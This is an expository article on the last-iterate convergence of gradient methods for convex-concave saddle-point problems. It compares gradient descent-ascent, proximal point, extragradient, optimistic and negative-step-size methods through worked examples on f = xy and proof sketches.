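# Last-iterate convergence of saddle-point methods for convex-concave problems, and what linear rates require

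## Saddle-point problems and what it means for the final iterate to converge

A saddle-point problem, or min-max problem, is an optimisation problem with two opposed parties. One picks a vector x to make a function f(x, y) small, and the other picks a vector y to make the same f(x, y) large. The usual notation is

min over x in X, max over y in Y, of f(x, y),

where X and Y are the sets of allowed choices. Zero-sum games have this form, because whatever one player wins the other loses. So do many optimisation problems with constraints, once a price on each violation (a Lagrange multiplier) takes the part of y. Machine learning meets the form wherever a model trains against an opponent. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, give as examples training on adversarial inputs, robust optimisation, reinforcement learning and generative adversarial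 networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

Algorithms for these problems produce a sequence of points, or iterates, each consisting of an x and a y. Last-iterate convergence means that the points themselves converge to a solution. Many classical theorems establish only the weaker result that the running average of the points converges to a solution.

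The smallest interesting example is f(x, y) = xy, with x and y single numbers.

### Saddle points and the convex-concave condition

A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither party gains by moving alone:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every allowed x and y.

For f = xy on the whole plane the only such pair is (0, 0). If x = 0 the product is 0 whatever y does, and likewise with the roles exchanged, so both inequalities hold as equalities. Anywhere else somebody can do better: at x = 0.1 the maximiser wants y as large as possible. Game theorists call a saddle point of a zero-sum game a Nash equilibrium. The name "saddle" comes from the graph, which for xy rises along the line x = y and falls along x = −y. (Readers who know saddle points as places where a minimising method stalls should set that association aside, since here the saddle is the goal.)

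The example arises in the game of matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one pays the other 1 if the coins agree and receives 1 if they differ. If the payer shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability r, the expected payment is (2p − 1)(2r − 1). This is xy, with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2r − 1 both between −1 and 1. At the saddle point x = y = 0, both players show heads with probability 1/2. In a matrix game, the players choose probability vectors x and y, and the payoff is x'Gy, where G is a table of payments and x' is x written as a row.

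The function f is convex-concave if fixing any y leaves a convex function of x, and fixing any x leaves a concave function of y. A function of one variable is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, and concave if its graph never falls below any such segment. For example, xy is convex-concave because its graph is a straight line in each variable when the other is fixed, and a straight line is both convex and concave.

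If f is not convex in x and concave in y, the value can depend on who moves first. For example, f(x, y) = (x − y)² on 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1 is convex in both x and y. If the maximiser chooses y first, the minimiser sets x = y and the value is 0. If the minimiser chooses first, the best choice is x = 1/2, the maximiser then picks y = 0 or y = 1, and the value is 1/4. Because these values differ, f has no saddle point. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders give the same value for matrix games, and later theorems extended this to convex-concave functions on closed, bounded, convex sets.

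Boundedness also guarantees that a saddle point exists, as Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) note in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*. On unbounded sets there may be none. For example, f(x, y) = x is convex-concave but has no minimum in x over the real line. A problem can also have many saddle points. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, write the solutions as the set Z* of all pairs of an optimal x with an optimal y. This set is convex and often contains more than one point. For example, duplicating a row of G that the minimiser uses is enough to produce a segment of solutions.

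### The operator F

It is convenient to join the two variables into one point z = (x, y) and the two gradients into one vector,

F(z) = (gradient of f in x, minus the gradient of f in y).

Because of the minus sign in F, a step against F goes in the right direction for both players, downhill in x and uphill in y. Gradient methods subtract eta times F from the current point, where eta is a small step size. For f = xy, the operator is F(x, y) = (y, −x).

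If f is convex-concave, then F is monotone, which means that the inner product of F(z) − F(w) with z − w is at least 0 for any two points z and w. Adding four tangent-line inequalities, two from convexity in x and two from concavity in y, proves this because all the function values cancel. In the running example, the inner product is exactly 0 for every pair of points. When w is the saddle point, this means that F(z) is perpendicular to the line from z to the solution, so the gradients have no component towards the solution.

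A strongly monotone F does have such a pull. The inner product of F(z) − F(w) and z − w is then at least mu times the squared distance between z and w, for some mu > 0. Adding (mu/2)x² − (mu/2)y² to xy gives F(x, y) = (mu·x + y, −x + mu·y), for which the inner product equals mu times the squared distance. The other constant in nearly every theorem is the Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast F changes: the length of F(z) − F(w) is at most L times the distance between z and w. For xy, L = 1. The ratio kappa = L/mu is the condition number, and a large kappa means the pull towards the solution is weak compared with how fast F can change. With mu = 0.1 in the modified example, kappa is about 10.

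When x and y range over whole spaces, a point is a saddle exactly where F(z) = 0. Constraints change this. Let x lie between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, still with f = xy. The saddle is (1, 1), because the maximiser pushes y up to its limit and the minimiser then pushes x down to its own. Yet F(1, 1) = (1, −1), which is not zero. What characterises the solution is a variational inequality: z* solves the problem if

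the inner product of F(z*) with z − z* is at least 0 for every allowed z.

At (1, 1) this inner product is (x − 1) + (1 − y), and both terms are nonnegative in the box. Without constraints, the inequality reduces to F(z*) = 0 (Zheng, Li and So, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*).

### Three measures of error

The literature uses three measures of how close an iterate z is to a solution. The most direct is the distance from z to the nearest point of the solution set Z*, which for the objective xy is √(x² + y²). However, this distance can't be computed without knowing the solution.

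The duality gap (or primal-dual gap) is the total that the two parties could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stood still:

gap(x, y) = max over v of f(x, v) − min over u of f(u, y).

The duality gap is never negative and equals 0 only at a saddle point. In matching pennies, with x and y between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|, so the point (0.3, 0.4) has a gap of 0.7 and lies at distance 0.5 from the saddle point (0, 0).

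On the whole plane, the same formula gives an infinite gap at every point except (0, 0), as Jiang and Mokhtari (2022) point out in *Generalized Optimistic Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*. At (0.001, 0), for example, 0.001v grows without limit as v increases. An algorithm could therefore get very close to the solution and still have an infinite error. Papers avoid this by restricting u and v to bounded sets. Golowich and colleagues use balls of radius D around x* and y*, which turns the gap for xy into D(|x| + |y|). They take D proportional to the distance between the starting point and the solution, because the iterates of many convergent methods never leave a region of that size.

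The restricted gap depends on the radius D, so a bound on it means little unless D is known. Jiang and Mokhtari state that the restricted gap is never negative if the bounded sets contain a saddle point, but that a value of 0 guarantees a saddle point only for points in the interior of those sets. For example, if u and v range over the numbers from 0 to 1, the sets contain the saddle point of xy, which is (0, 0), but the restricted gap is also 0 at (−1, 1).

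The remaining measure is the gradient norm, the length of F(z). Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, prefer it because it is directly observable, whereas the gap can be hard to measure in practice. It also makes sense when f is not convex-concave. For f(x, y) = xy, it equals the distance to the saddle point.

In general the measures differ. Convexity and concavity give one useful inequality: the restricted gap is at most the gradient norm times the largest distance from z to a point of the bounded sets, so a small gradient norm forces a small gap. It does not force a small distance. For f = 0.0005(x² − y²) the gradient norm at (1, 0) is 0.001 while the solution is a full unit away. Strong monotonicity limits the damage, since for an unconstrained problem it gives

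mu × distance ≤ gradient norm ≤ L × distance.

Under constraints, the plain gradient norm is a poor measure of convergence. In the box example, it is the square root of 2 at the exact solution (1, 1). Cai and colleagues instead use the tangent residual, which is the length of F after removing the part that only pushes against the boundary. At (1, 1), a step against F would take x below 1 and y above 1. The box blocks both moves, so the residual is 0.

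### Last, averaged and best iterate

After T steps, an algorithm has produced the points z_1, ..., z_T. The last iterate is z_T, the averaged iterate is the mean of all T points, and the best iterate is the one with the smallest error.

The last, best and average iterates can behave very differently on the same run. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses min-max of xy as a simple case of iterates that cycle around the saddle. In an idealised version, each step is a quarter turn, so the iterates repeat the cycle (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1). Every point is at distance 1 from the solution, so the last and best iterates always have error 1. The average still converges to the saddle because the errors cancel over each cycle. It is exactly (0, 0) after the first four points and at most 1.42/T from the saddle after T steps.

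A best-iterate guarantee ensures that at least one iterate has small error. Finding that iterate requires storing the iterates or tracking the error during the run. Tracking is easy for the gradient norm but takes more computation for the gap, because each evaluation of the gap requires solving two optimisation problems. If the error never increases from one step to the next, the last iterate is also the best, and several proofs of last-iterate convergence rely on finding an error measure with this property.

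### Linear and sublinear rates

Some theorems prove only that the last iterate eventually converges, which doesn't help the user decide when to stop. A rate bounds the error after a given number of steps. The rate is linear if the error after t steps is at most C·q^t for constants C and q < 1, so each step multiplies the bound by q. This is called linear because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps, though it is also called exponential or geometric convergence. Sublinear rates are slower than any linear rate. Common ones are O(1/T) and O(1/√T), which mean that the error after T steps is at most a constant times 1/T or 1/√T.

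With q = 0.9, ten times more accuracy costs about 22 further steps, however accurate the answer already is. With an error of 1/T it costs ten times as many steps in total, and with 1/√T a hundred times as many. Setting all constants to 1 gives these step counts:

| Target error | 0.9^T | 1/T | 1/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
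| 0.000001 | 132 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

A linear rate eventually gives a smaller error than a 1/T rate, but this may take many steps. In the top row, where q = 0.9999, each further digit of accuracy takes about 23,000 steps, and an error of 1/T remains smaller until roughly step 117,000.

Rates also depend on the measure of error, which makes it easy to compare papers incorrectly. Yoon and Ryu state a rate of O(1/k²) after k steps for the squared gradient norm, which is O(1/k) for the norm itself. Squaring an error that converges linearly with factor q changes the factor to q², so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the rate remains linear.

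### Why the last point matters

People normally use the final weights from a training run. Zheng and colleagues say last iterates are worth studying for a practical reason, because optimisation algorithms return the final point and not an average of the path. According to *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026), practitioners prefer the last iterate, but the standard guarantees for variational inequalities are for averaged iterates. Wei and colleagues describe averaging as "usually prohibited" for large neural networks.

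## Why gradient descent-ascent spirals and how look-ahead steps stop it

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest gradient method for saddle-point problems. Each step goes against F, which moves x downhill and y uphill:

z_{t+1} = z_t − eta·F(z_t).

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) never reaches the saddle point of f = xy, however small the step size eta is. It fails because it evaluates the gradient at the current iterate, and the standard remedy is to evaluate it at a look-ahead point instead.

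### Simultaneous GDA on f = xy

Since F(x, y) = (y, −x), one step of GDA is

x_{t+1} = x_t − eta·y_t, y_{t+1} = y_t + eta·x_t.

Both players use the old point, so this version is also called simultaneous GDA. Squaring the two lines and adding them gives cross terms −2·eta·x_t·y_t and +2·eta·x_t·y_t, which cancel. What remains is

x_{t+1}² + y_{t+1}² = (1 + eta²)(x_t² + y_t²).

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance to the saddle by 1 + eta². With eta = 0.1, the first step goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), and the squared distance rises from 1 to 1.01. After 100 steps it is 2.70. The point also turns by about 5.7 degrees per step, so it goes around the saddle about once every 63 steps.

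F(z) has no component towards the saddle, so each GDA step moves along a tangent to a circle centred on the saddle and ends outside that circle. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) uses this picture to explain why the gap between the algorithm and the smooth circular motion compounds.

Shrinking the steps does not bring the iterates closer to the saddle point. With step sizes eta_t, the squared distance after T steps is its starting value times the product of the factors 1 + eta_t², which is never below 1. For eta_t = 1/√t the product is exactly T + 1. For eta_t = 1/t it levels off at about 3.68, so the iterates end up nearly twice as far away as they started.

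The same happens in higher dimensions. For f = x'Ey with an invertible matrix E, a change of coordinates splits the problem into separate copies of xy, one for each singular value sigma of E (the factors by which E stretches its principal directions). Each copy behaves like the example with eta·sigma in place of eta. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) proves that simultaneous GDA diverges on every such problem.

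### Why the average can still converge

GDA nevertheless has a classical guarantee, which concerns the average of its iterates. The proof uses regret, the amount by which a player's total loss exceeds what one fixed choice would have cost in the same rounds. Over T rounds, the minimiser's regret against a fixed x is the sum of f(x_t, y_t) − f(x, y_t). The maximiser's regret against a fixed y is the sum of f(x_t, y) − f(x_t, y_t). Adding the two cancels f(x_t, y_t) and leaves

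total regret = sum over t of [f(x_t, y) − f(x, y_t)].

Jensen's inequality now brings in the average. It states that a convex function's value at an average of points is at most the average of its values at those points, and for a concave function the inequality reverses. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the x_t and the y_t. Because f is convex in x and concave in y,

f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ) ≤ (total regret)/T.

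If x and y are the best responses to ȳ and x̄, the left side is the duality gap of the average point. So the gap goes to zero whenever total regret grows more slowly than T. The argument doesn't cover the last point, because Jensen's inequality applies only to the average.

It remains to bound the regret of GDA. For any comparison point z, expanding the square gives

|z_{t+1} − z|² = |z_t − z|² − 2·eta·⟨F(z_t), z_t − z⟩ + eta²·|F(z_t)|²,

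where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and | | is length. (With constraints, GDA projects each new point back onto the allowed set, which can only make the left side smaller.) Convexity and concavity imply that ⟨F(z_t), z_t − z⟩ is at least f(x_t, y) − f(x, y_t). Summing over t, the squared distances cancel in pairs, and

total regret ≤ D²/(2·eta) + eta·G²·T/2,

where D is the distance from the first point to z and G is an upper bound on the length of F along the path. The choice eta = D/(G√T) makes the right side DG√T, so the gap of the average is at most DG/√T. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, credit this 1/√T rate for GDA with bounded gradients to Nedić and Ozdaglar, who published it in 2009.

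The bound G is restrictive because, on the whole plane, the length of F equals the distance from the saddle, which GDA keeps increasing. Starting from (1, 0) with eta = 0.1, the average of the first 100 points lies 0.26 from the saddle, while the last point lies 1.64 away. With eta = 0.01 and 10,000 points, the average is 0.009 away and the last point is 1.65 away. But if eta stays at 0.1 for 10,000 steps, the average is about 4 × 10^18 from the saddle. Averaging works on this problem only if the user shrinks eta as the number of steps grows.

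On a bounded set, projection keeps the iterates bounded. In matching pennies, x and y stay between −1 and 1, so the average converges to the saddle, but the iterates spiral out until they reach the sides of the square, then keep circling there.

### Taking turns produces a cycle

In alternating GDA the players move one after the other, and the maximiser responds to the minimiser's new position:

x_{t+1} = x_t − eta·y_t, y_{t+1} = y_t + eta·x_{t+1}.

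With eta = 1 and a start at (1, 0), this gives (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1), and then (1, 0) again, after which the sequence repeats. The average of these six points is the saddle point. Simultaneous GDA with the same eta multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by 64 over six steps.

Alternating GDA keeps x² + y² − eta·x·y constant, and this quantity equals 1 at all six points above. For eta below 2, the iterates therefore stay on an ellipse around the saddle. With eta = 0.1 and the start (1, 0), their squared distance from the saddle stays between 0.952 and 1.053. Bailey and colleagues found the corresponding conserved quantity for every unconstrained bilinear game and showed that, from almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

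Alternating steps cannot do better than this because each one moves x by a multiple of y, or y by a multiple of x. Such a move is a shear, and shears preserve area. A disc of starting points therefore keeps its area through any number of alternating steps, but a method that sent the whole disc to the saddle would shrink its area to zero. A simultaneous step multiplies area by 1 + eta².

Taking turns does improve the average iterate. Bailey and colleagues proved that a player using alternating updates with any fixed step size has regret below a constant, whatever the opponent does, while simultaneous GDA has regret of order √T even with well-chosen steps. Constraints make the analysis harder because the projection destroys the conserved quantity. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1/T rate for the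 averaged iterate in matrix games with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. For other matrix games, it proves this rate only near a solution. The paper's numerically computed worst cases for runs of 5 to 50 steps suggest that the 1/T rate holds more widely and that simultaneous GDA is limited to 1/√T.

Alternating updates are a standard way to speed up the regret-minimising methods behind superhuman poker programs, which output an average strategy. Alternation helps little when the last iterate is needed, because on xy alternating GDA keeps circling the saddle without converging to it.

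### The proximal point method

Suppose the player could use the gradient at the point where the step ends instead of the point where it begins. That is the proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970 and Rockafellar studied for saddle-point problems in 1976:

z_{t+1} = z_t − eta·F(z_{t+1}).

The new point z_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving an equation. Equivalently, z_{t+1} is the saddle point of f(x, y) + |x − x_t|²/(2·eta) − |y − y_t|²/(2·eta). The added terms make this problem strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, so it is easier than the original, but solving such a problem at every step often takes too much computation.

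For f = xy the equation has an explicit solution,

x_{t+1} = (x_t − eta·y_t)/(1 + eta²), y_{t+1} = (y_t + eta·x_t)/(1 + eta²).

This is the GDA point divided by 1 + eta². GDA multiplies the squared distance by 1 + eta², and dividing both coordinates by 1 + eta² divides the squared distance by (1 + eta²)². The proximal point method therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + eta²), which is below 1 for every positive eta.

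The same thing holds for any monotone F. If z* is an unconstrained saddle point, rearranging the update gives

|z_{t+1} − z*|² = |z_t − z*|² − |z_{t+1} − z_t|² − 2·eta·⟨F(z_{t+1}), z_{t+1} − z*⟩.

Monotonicity makes the last inner product nonnegative, so the distance to z* cannot increase, and it decreases whenever the point moves. In the corresponding identity for GDA, the term |z_{t+1} − z_t|² has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and when the objective is xy, this term alone produces the outward spiral.

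### Extragradient and optimistic steps

The extragradient method (EG), which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, estimates the gradient at the destination by taking a trial step first:

trial point: z' = z_t − eta·F(z_t)
actual step: z_{t+1} = z_t − eta·F(z').

From (1, 0) with eta = 0.1, the trial point is the GDA point (1, 0.1), where F is (0.1, −1). The actual step uses this value of F and moves from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), whose squared distance from the saddle is 0.9901. The trial step required one extra gradient and turned the direction of motion slightly inwards.

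Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), due to Popov in 1980, saves the extra gradient by reusing the previous one:

z_{t+1} = z_t − 2·eta·F(z_t) + eta·F(z_{t−1}).

The combination 2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}) equals F(z_t) plus the latest change in F, so it approximates F(z_{t+1}) if F changes by about the same amount in the next step.

Writing each point as one complex number w = x + iy makes the factors for xy easy to derive. Multiplication by i turns a point by 90 degrees, and −F(z) corresponds to i·w. A GDA step then multiplies w by 1 + i·eta, whose squared length is 1 + eta², as before. In EG the trial point is (1 + i·eta)·w, and the actual step gives

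w + i·eta·(1 + i·eta)·w = (1 − eta² + i·eta)·w.

The squared length of this multiplier is (1 − eta²)² + eta² = 1 − eta² + eta⁴.

OGDA depends on two earlier points, so it has no single factor that is valid from the first step. Its update is w_{t+1} = (1 + 2i·eta)·w_t − i·eta·w_{t−1}. Trying w_t = λ^t leads to the quadratic equation

λ² − (1 + 2i·eta)·λ + i·eta = 0,

whose roots are λ = a + i·eta, with a = (1 ± √(1 − 4·eta²))/2. The two values of a add up to 1 and multiply to eta², so the squared length of a root, a² + eta², is a² + a(1 − a) = a. After the first few steps the larger root dominates, and each step multiplies the squared distance by about

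(1 + √(1 − 4·eta²))/2,

for eta up to 1/2. The following table compares the methods at eta = 0.1, starting from a squared distance of 1.

| Method | Factor for the squared distance | Value at eta = 0.1 | After 100 steps | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 + eta² | 1.010000 | 2.70 | 1 |
| Proximal point | 1/(1 + eta²) | 0.990099 | 0.37 | solves an equation |
| EG | 1 − eta² + eta⁴ | 0.990100 | 0.37 | 2 |
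| OGDA (long run) | (1 + √(1 − 4·eta²))/2 | 0.989898 | 0.36 | 1 |

The figure for OGDA is the long-run factor raised to the 100th power. A run whose first step is an ordinary GDA step ends at 0.37, because the early steps lose about 2 per cent. The three convergent methods make nearly the same progress per step at this step size, but EG computes two gradients per step. With 100 gradients, EG takes 50 steps and only reaches 0.61.

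The methods' factors differ more at larger steps. At eta = 0.5 they are 0.8 for the proximal point method, 0.8125 for EG and 0.5 for OGDA. On xy, EG stops converging at eta = 1 and OGDA at 1/√3, about 0.577, while the proximal point method converges for any eta. Zhang and Yu derived exact convergence conditions like these for general bilinear problems, where the limit applies to eta times the largest singular value.

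The smallest singular value determines how fast the method converges. If the singular values are 1 and 0.01, a step size of 0.5 acts like a step size of 0.005 in the direction of the smaller one, and reducing the squared distance in that direction by a factor of ten takes about 92,000 steps.

### EG and OGDA as approximate proximal point steps

The near agreement of the factors has a general explanation. For f = x'By, the proximal point update for x is

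x_{t+1} = (I + eta²·BB')⁻¹·(x_t − eta·B·y_t),

where I is the identity matrix. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, expand the inverse in powers of eta. Replacing it by I gives GDA exactly. Replacing it by I − eta²·BB' and dropping the terms of order eta³ gives EG. OGDA comes out of the same expansion with the previous gradient substituted in the eta² term. They prove that for any sufficiently smooth f, one step of EG or OGDA differs from one proximal point step by an error that vanishes faster than eta². For GDA the error is of order eta², which is as large as the contraction that the proximal point method achieves on xy.

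On a bilinear problem, the proximal point method shrinks the squared distance to the solution by a factor that depends on eta² and the smallest singular value. EG and OGDA approximate this method, so they also converge if their approximation error is smaller than that decrease. Mokhtari and colleagues use this argument to prove linear rates for both methods. They also show that OGDA still converges on bilinear problems when the weight on the latest change in F is slightly smaller than the main step, so its coefficients need not be exactly 2 and −1. Nemirovski had already interpreted EG as an approximate proximal method in 2004, in a more general form.

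Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, point out that GDA, EG and OGDA all have the same limit as eta goes to zero. This limit is the differential equation dz/dt = −F(z), whose solutions on xy are circles around the saddle, so it hides the differences between the methods. When they also keep the terms of order eta, the resulting equations differ between the methods. On xy, a step of EG is a step of GDA plus the extra move −eta²·z, which points straight at the saddle. GDA's drift away from the saddle is also of order eta² per step, and the extra move is large enough to reverse it.

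The analogy with proximal point steps compares single steps on a smooth problem, and it is close only when eta·L is small. On xy, OGDA contracts much faster than the proximal point method at eta = 0.5 and diverges at eta = 0.6.

### Popov's convergence proof

The calculations above cover bilinear problems without constraints. Popov's 1980 paper proved more generally that the last iterate of OGDA converges for every smooth convex-concave problem with a saddle point, with or without constraints. Orabona (2026) restates the full proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* and remarks that few people knew of the result and that later authors proved weaker ones. In 2018, for example, Daskalakis and colleagues showed only that OGDA reaches a neighbourhood of the solution on bilinear games.

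Popov's method keeps main points z_t and trial points z'_t. Write P for projection onto the allowed set, meaning the nearest allowed point. Each step computes one new gradient and uses it twice:

g_t = F(z'_t)
z_{t+1} = P(z_t − eta·g_t)
z'_{t+1} = P(z_{t+1} − eta·g_t).

Without constraints, P has no effect, and eliminating the main points gives the one-line OGDA formula for the trial points. By the theorem, the main points converge to a saddle point if F is Lipschitz with constant L, the allowed set is closed and convex, and eta is below 1/(3L).

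The proof tracks the squared distance to an arbitrary saddle point u. A basic property of projections gives

|z_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |z_t − u|² − |z_{t+1} − z_t|² − 2·eta·⟨g_t, z_{t+1} − u⟩.

Because f is convex-concave, ⟨g_t, z'_t − u⟩ is at least 0, so the inequality still holds with z'_t in place of u in the last term. Next, Popov splits the move from z_t to z_{t+1} at the trial point z'_t and uses the fact that z'_t is itself a projection. The result is

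|z_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |z_t − u|² − |z_{t+1} − z'_t|² − |z'_t − z_t|² + 2·eta·⟨g_{t−1} − g_t, z_{t+1} − z'_t⟩.

Only the last term can increase the distance, and it is the cost of having made the trial step with an old gradient. The Lipschitz condition bounds |g_{t−1} − g_t| by L times the distance between the last two trial points, which is at most L·(|z'_t − z_t| + |z_t − z'_{t−1}|). Applying 2ab ≤ a² + b² to each product then gives

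|z_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |z_t − u|² − (1 − 2·eta·L)·|z_{t+1} − z'_t|² − (1 − eta·L)·|z'_t − z_t|² + eta·L·|z_t − z'_{t−1}|².

The positive term on the right is the squared gap |z_{t+1} − z'_t|² from the step before. When we add up the inequalities over many steps, each such gap appears once with coefficient −(1 − 2·eta·L) and once with +eta·L, for a total of −(1 − 3·eta·L). This total is negative exactly when eta is below 1/(3L), and the proof requires that condition only here.

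Two facts follow from the sum. The main points stay within a bounded region, and the gaps |z_{t+1} − z'_t| and |z'_t − z_t| shrink to zero, since otherwise the accumulated decrease would make a squared distance negative. A bounded sequence has at least one cluster point, a point z̄ that the sequence approaches again and again. Near z̄ the main point, its trial point and the next main point are all close together, so by continuity

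z̄ = P(z̄ − eta·F(z̄)).

This is another way to write the variational inequality that characterises solutions, so z̄ is a saddle point.

The proof must still rule out that the sequence comes near z̄ and then moves away. Since u was an arbitrary saddle point, the proof can set u = z̄ and start the sum at a late step N where z_N is very near z̄. The squared distance to z̄ at every later step is then at most |z_N − z̄|² + eta·L·|z_N − z'_{N−1}|², which can be made arbitrarily small by the choice of N. So the whole sequence converges to z̄.

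The proof does not use strong convexity or assume a unique solution. If the problem has many saddle points, the starting point and the step size determine which one the method finds. The threshold 1/(3L) is sufficient but not always necessary. On xy, for example, the threshold is 1/3, but OGDA converges for step sizes up to 0.577. The proof's main weakness is that it gives no rate. It shows that the squares of the gaps have a finite sum, which limits how many gaps can be large, but a large one may come late. Bounding the error of the final iterate after a given number of steps required other arguments, which came decades later.

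### Plain GDA with negative steps

For decades the usual conclusion from xy was that GDA needs some added ingredient, such as a trial step or a remembered gradient. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, showed that unusual step sizes are enough. Let x use step size alpha_t and y use beta_t, so that

x_{t+1} = x_t − alpha_t·y_t, y_{t+1} = y_t + beta_t·x_t.

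One such step multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + alpha_t·beta_t. This factor is never below 1 if the step sizes are never negative, or if alpha_t = beta_t at every step, since it is then 1 + alpha_t². In either case, a disc of starting points cannot shrink to the saddle. For it to shrink, alpha_t and beta_t must have opposite signs at some steps.

Constant step sizes fail for a different reason. With constant alpha = 0.1 and beta = −0.1, each step multiplies areas by 0.99, but it contracts one direction while stretching another. The point (1, −1) moves to (1.1, −1.1), then to (1.21, −1.21), and keeps growing by 10% per step. Convergence on xy therefore requires step sizes that vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative.

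The schedule that Shugart and Altschuler propose swaps the signs every step. In the first step x uses h and y uses −h, and in the second step x uses −h and y uses h. Starting from (x, y), the first step gives (x − h·y, y − h·x), and the second gives

x − h·y + h·(y − h·x) = (1 − h²)·x,
y − h·x + h·(x − h·y) = (1 − h²)·y.

All terms of order h cancel, and the point has moved straight towards the saddle. With h = 0.1, the first step multiplies the point (1, −1) by 1.1, moving it out to (1.1, −1.1), and the second multiplies the result by 0.9, bringing it back to (0.99, −0.99). After 100 steps the squared distance is 0.37 of its starting value, about the same as for EG, with one gradient per step. Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, in which a car goes forwards and then backwards at slightly different angles and ends up further to the side.

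On any bilinear problem, one such pair of steps equals one step of ordinary gradient descent, with step size h², on half the squared gradient norm, so the players reduce the gradient norm together. This gives a linear rate for the last iterate. Choosing h for each pair from the roots of Chebyshev polynomials, as in classical quadratic minimisation, gives the best rate that any method using only gradients can guarantee.

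Equal and opposite steps fail on other convex-concave problems. Suppose f depends only on x and equals x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 beyond. For small h, the gradient is 1 at both x = 3 and x = 3 − h, so the backward step exactly undoes the forward step and x returns to 3 after every pair of steps. For the general case, Shugart and Altschuler therefore keep some net forward movement. In each pair of steps, a coin toss chooses one player to step backwards by h and then forwards by h, while the other steps forwards by h and then waits. On average, each pair amounts to half a GDA step plus a move of order h² that lowers the gradient norm.

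With h below 1/(3L), the average of the expected squared gradient norms over T pairs is at most a constant times L²·D²/T, where D is the initial distance to a saddle point. Shugart and Altschuler's best choice, h = 2/(9L), gives a constant of 121.5. The guarantee covers the best iterate or one picked at random, but not the last. They consider a last-iterate version plausible because EG and OGDA have one, but they leave it open.

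Unlike EG and OGDA, the method also requires knowing which coordinates belong to the minimiser and which to the maximiser, so it does not extend to variational inequalities with an arbitrary monotone F, where no such division exists. Using one real step size for all coordinates reduces it to the symmetric case, which fails on xy.

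## How fast the final iterate converges without strong convexity

Popov's theorem guarantees that the last iterate of OGDA converges to a saddle point but gives no rate. The first rates for the last iterate appeared in 2020 and were slower than those for the average. After T steps of EG, the average has a duality gap of order 1/T, while the gap of the last iterate can be as large as order 1/√T. Anchoring, which adds a pull towards the starting point that weakens over time, reduces the last iterate's gap to order 1/T as well.

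From here on, F is monotone and L-Lipschitz, a saddle point z* exists, and D is the distance from the starting point z_0 to z*. Problems are unconstrained unless stated otherwise. Rates are for the gradient norm |F(z)| unless the word "squared" appears.

### Averaged and best iterates of EG

Write z'_t for the trial point of EG. Expanding the square of one EG step and applying the Lipschitz condition gives, for any point u and any eta up to 1/L,

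|z_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |z_t − u|² − 2·eta·⟨F(z'_t), z'_t − u⟩ − eta²(1 − eta²L²)·|F(z_t)|².

To bound the average, we drop the last term and sum over T steps. The squared distances cancel in pairs, and Jensen's inequality applies as it did for GDA, so the gap of the averaged trial points is at most R²/(2·eta·T), where R is the largest distance from z_0 to a comparison point u. The GDA bound had an extra term that grew with T and required a smaller eta. EG has no such term, so eta can stay fixed and the gap falls like 1/T. Nemirovski proved this rate in 2004, and no method that uses only gradients can guarantee a better order for the gap.

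Setting u = z* instead makes the inner product nonnegative, by monotonicity, and the sum becomes

eta²(1 − eta²L²)·(|F(z_0)|² + ... + |F(z_{T−1})|²) ≤ D².

So at least one of these T points has a gradient norm of at most D/(eta·√(1 − eta²L²)·√T), which gives a 1/√T rate for the best iterate. A rate for the last iterate follows if the gradient norm cannot grow much after reaching its smallest value.

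### From the best iterate to the last

Golowich and colleagues controlled this growth by also assuming that the derivative of F is Lipschitz with constant Λ. Under this assumption, the squared gradient norm can at most roughly double from the best iterate to the last. The last iterate then satisfies |F(z_T)| ≤ 2D/(eta√T), provided eta is no larger than the smaller of 1/(30L) and 5/(ΛD). They conjectured that a first-order method needs this assumption to reach a 1/√T rate.

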